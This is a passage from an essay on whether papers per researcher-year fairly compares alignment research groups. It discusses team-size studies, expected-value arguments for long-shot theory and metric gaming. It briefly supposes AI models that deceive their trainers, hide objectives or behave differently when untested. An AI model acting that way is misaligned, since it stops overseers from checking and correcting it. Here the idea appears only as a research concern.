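With b at 0.40, a group with ten times the budget of another group of the same quality would produce only 2.5 times as many papers, so the smaller group would look four times as productive per dollar. With b at 0.84, the smaller group would look about 1.4 times as productive. Fortin and Currie also calculated that two researchers with average grants would together write 20% more very highly cited papers than one researcher with a grant twice the average. They concluded that funders should give many small grants.

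The evidence for this is weaker than the conclusion suggests. Funding explained at most 28% of the variation between researchers, and none of the three slopes for total citations differed significantly from 1. The grants also paid for supplies, students and fieldwork, but not the professor's salary. If a professor costs $100,000 a year and has a $30,000 grant, doubling the grant raises the total cost by 23% and, with an exponent b of 0.40, raises the number of papers by 32%. Papers per dollar of total cost would then rise with the size of the grant.

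The blog post *Small science for the win?* (2013) instead criticizes Fortin and Currie for treating all scientific questions as equally hard. Finding the Higgs boson, a subatomic particle, took a very expensive machine and yielded only a handful of discovery papers. Dividing the same money among 3,000 small teams would have produced more papers but would not have found the particle. If harder questions need bigger grants and yield fewer papers, a count of papers will show diminishing returns even when the money is well spent. Some alignment experiments similarly require training a very large model, which a group of four can't afford.

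Size may also affect the kind of work people do. Wu, Wang and Evans (2017), in *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It*, analysed more than 50 million papers, patents and software projects, and published the final version in *Nature* in 2019. They used a disruption index, which rests on the idea that a paper has displaced earlier work if later authors cite it without citing its sources:

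disruption = (A − B) ÷ (A + B + C)

A is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, B is the number that cite both, and C is the number that cite only the references. If A is 60 and B and C are 20 each, the index is 0.4. It runs from −1, for a paper that only develops earlier work, to 1.

Wu and colleagues found that papers became 70% less disruptive as teams grew from one member to fifty. Solo authors were as likely as teams of five to write a paper among the 5% most cited, but 72% more likely to write one among the 5% most disruptive. Nearly two thirds of the effect remained when the researchers compared the same scientists in teams of different sizes. Small teams also gained recognition later, so a short assessment period would undervalue their work.

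Other researchers dispute even the direction of the effect. The index tends to fall as reference lists get longer, and both reference lists and teams have grown over the decades. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2024), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, corrected for this and found that disruption rose slightly with team size, by 0.09 standard deviations between teams of 2 and 25. Leibel and Bornmann (2025), in *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics*, ran 320 versions of the analysis on the same data and reproduced both results. In the 60 versions they considered most defensible, larger teams were usually less disruptive, but the average gap between teams of two and seven was about 0.05 standard deviations, compared with 0.3 between a median author and one at the 90th percentile.

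The argument resumed in October 2026 with *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* (Huang and Xie, 2026), which compared each paper with one of its references at a time and averaged the scores, so that a long reference list would not in itself lower a paper's score. On this measure, larger teams were more disruptive in every decade from the 1970s to the 2010s. *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science* (Lin, Yang and Wu, 2026) replied that the new average gives too much weight to obscure references. Of 511 Nobel Prize-winning papers, 107 had negative scores on the original index, meaning that they developed earlier work, and 106 of those had positive scores on the new one. Among papers with equally long reference lists, Lin and his colleagues still found that larger teams did more strongly developmental work.

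None of this justifies correcting for size in alignment. The direction of the effect is in doubt, the careful estimates are small, and the original study found exceptions in engineering and computing, where researchers publish mainly at conferences. These studies also define a team as the people who wrote one paper, so Irving, Christiano and Amodei count as a team of three for their debate proposal, even though they worked at OpenAI.

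Even if returns diminish as groups grow, the ratio may still be useful to a donor, who has good reason to prefer a group that produces more per dollar because it is small. The ratio becomes unfair when someone comparing research philosophies mistakes the effect of group size for the effect of theory.

### Rare and conditional payoffs

Defenders of theory can also say that the ratio measures the wrong part of the distribution. A theoretical agenda may fail nearly every time and still be worth funding, if success would be valuable enough. A worst-case-motivated agenda has a further condition, because its result may matter only if AI systems turn out to be dangerous in the way it assumes. Its expected value is

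chance of that danger × chance of success × value of success

Suppose a company team and a theory group each do 100 researcher-years of work. The company team produces ten techniques worth 1 each, for a total of 10. The theory group has a 2% chance of finding a method that works even on a model trying to deceive its trainers. There is a 10% chance that such models appear and defeat ordinary methods, in which case the theory group's method is worth 10,000. The expected value of the theory group's work is 0.1 × 0.02 × 10,000 = 20, twice that of the company team's, although the group would find no method 98% of the time.

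These numbers are invented, and small changes reverse the result. If the chance of success is 0.2% instead of 2%, the theory group's expected value is 2. The company team could also have a small chance of solving the dangerous case, and a defender of theory who counts the theory group's improbable successes has to count the company team's too. If the company team's chance is 1%, it adds 0.1 × 0.01 × 10,000 = 10 to that team's total, which then equals the theory group's total at the original 2%.

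A poor record hardly counts against a claim of this kind, since promising and hopeless long shots would both go a long time without results. The evidence has to come from testing the separate parts of the formula. Experiments could show whether ordinary training ever gives models hidden objectives, which would change the estimated chance of danger. If researchers looked hard for hidden objectives in increasingly capable models and never found them, the estimate should fall. A defender might reply that a capable deceiver would hide, which is reasonable after one negative result but makes the claim untestable if it is the reply to every possible result.

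Intermediate results are evidence about whether an agenda will succeed. Suppose a funder thinks there is a 20% chance that an agenda is promising. If it is, the group working on it has a 50% chance of proving a certain theorem within five years, compared with 10% if it isn't. If the group proves the theorem in that time, the chance that the agenda is promising rises to 56%. If it doesn't, the chance falls to 12%. Five years without the theorem is evidence against the agenda, but not enough to dismiss it. Proofs that a goal is impossible under the agenda's own assumptions would be stronger evidence against it.

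### No agreed test of progress

Alignment researchers have no equivalent of the clinical trial, which lets cancer researchers find out whether a drug works even when they disagree about theory. They can score a model on particular failures, as Chen and colleagues did with their agents, but some of the failures that worry theorists would appear only in systems that don't exist yet, or only when the model believed nobody was testing it.

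Papers per researcher-year could keep rising without anyone noticing that the work has little value. If most people in a field work on problems that turn out not to matter, they will still cite and hire one another, and funders who defer to them will pay for more of the same work.

Machine learning makes progress because experiments soon expose ideas that don't work. Interpretability and other experimental agendas get some of the same feedback, so their output is probably a better guide to value than the output of theoretical work. The usual reply is that companies would notice and fix problems with quick feedback anyway, while the most dangerous problems give no warning. If so, that is a reason to fund some work without good feedback, but it doesn't help funders tell good work of that kind from bad.

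The ratio still has a modest use, because it shows how much more valuable a group's papers would have to be to make up for publishing fewer of them. If a company team publishes 2 papers per researcher-year and a theory group publishes 0.5, the theory group produces more value per researcher-year only if its average paper is worth more than four times as much as the company team's. Critics and defenders can then argue about whether the difference is that large, which counting papers can't determine.

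### Producing whatever counts

A group that knows how a funder will judge it can improve its score without doing better research. It can split one paper into three, or choose easy problems. It can also report fewer researcher-years by classifying researchers as engineers or relying on unpaid visitors. A group that keeps research private for safety reasons, as MIRI began to do in 2018, would be under pressure to publish it.

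AI agents make it much easier to pad a paper count. Gusev and Bernal Neira argue that counting papers depends on the assumptions that a result takes a long time to produce and that its author has checked it. They argue that neither holds when agents do the work. A group could raise its papers per researcher-year tenfold by publishing drafts that nobody in the group has read.

Other indicators also give groups reasons to change what they publish. Weaker papers lower a group's average citations per paper, so a group judged on that average gains by withholding them. If it is judged on citations per researcher, it gains by publishing them.

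The problem is much smaller when an assessor evaluates past work. MIRI's researchers in 2015 didn't choose their projects to improve a ratio that someone would calculate in 2026. When groups can anticipate a funding decision, the assessor can read a random sample of their papers and give no credit for padding. The assessor could also keep the measure secret until the assessment period ends, but that conflicts with DORA's request that funders state their criteria.

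### Alternatives to the ratio

A funder could ask experts to judge each agenda's best results, as Open Philanthropy did with MIRI in 2016. This deals with differences in value directly, but it takes a lot of staff time. Ten such reviews, at about 100 hours of a programme officer's time each, would take half a researcher-year, not counting the time of advisors and outside academics. *Testing the trade-off between productivity and quality in research activities* (2018) points out that national assessments based on peer review have avoided measuring productivity, because reviewers would have to read everything an institution produced.

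Judging only the best results also gives larger groups an advantage again. Suppose each researcher in a group of 4 and a group of 40 writes one paper, and paper quality follows the same bell curve in both groups. The best of the 40 papers will on average be about 1.1 standard deviations better than the best of the 4. If the groups instead submit one paper per four researchers, the larger group submits its best ten, and the average gap falls to about 0.2 standard deviations.

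Experts may also be wrong. Fortin and Currie found that researchers whose grants increased did not have more impact afterward on average, and they cite a finding that reviewers' scores at the US National Institutes of Health did not correlate strongly with later productivity. Judging finished work should be easier than predicting future work. But an expert who thinks agent foundations is irrelevant to modern AI will give its best theorem a low mark, so the choice of experts could determine the result.

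Judging a group by milestones it stated in advance takes less work. The group says what it expects to achieve and by when, and an outsider later checks whether it did. This suits theory better than counting papers does, since a single theorem can be the milestone. The main difficulty is writing a milestone that is precise enough to check and hard enough to matter.

Even a carefully worded milestone can leave room for dispute. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for settling whether solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow always stay smooth. According to Gusev and Bernal Neira, the proof that OpenAI announced in September 2026 concerns versions of the problem in which an outside force drives the fluid, while most people think of the versions without one. The institute nevertheless said that the problem "has apparently been settled", although independent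 review of the proof was still incomplete. An alignment milestone such as "a method for detecting deception" would leave far more room for dispute. Judging groups by milestones also penalises a group that changes direction after discovering halfway through that it was pursuing the wrong goal, even though that change may be the most useful thing it does.

The easiest alternative is to keep the ratio but compare only groups of similar kind and size. Abramo and D'Angelo recommend comparing researchers only within narrow fields, and the Italian system sorts its professors into 370 such fields. In one of their examples, a specialist in blood diseases has an FSS of 1.2 and a vascular surgeon has 0.7. But the surgeon is at the 91st percentile in their field and the blood specialist is at the 78th in theirs, because vascular surgeons publish less and are cited less often.

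A narrow field of alignment may have too few researchers for a percentile to mean much. Theory, for example, has only about a dozen FTEs on McAleese's 2025 list. A group could also rank first in a field where nobody is making progress. Ranking groups within a field works better for company teams, which are larger and more alike, provided that they disclose their headcounts. It can't help a donor choose between MIRI's kind of research and Anthropic's, because it never compares the two.
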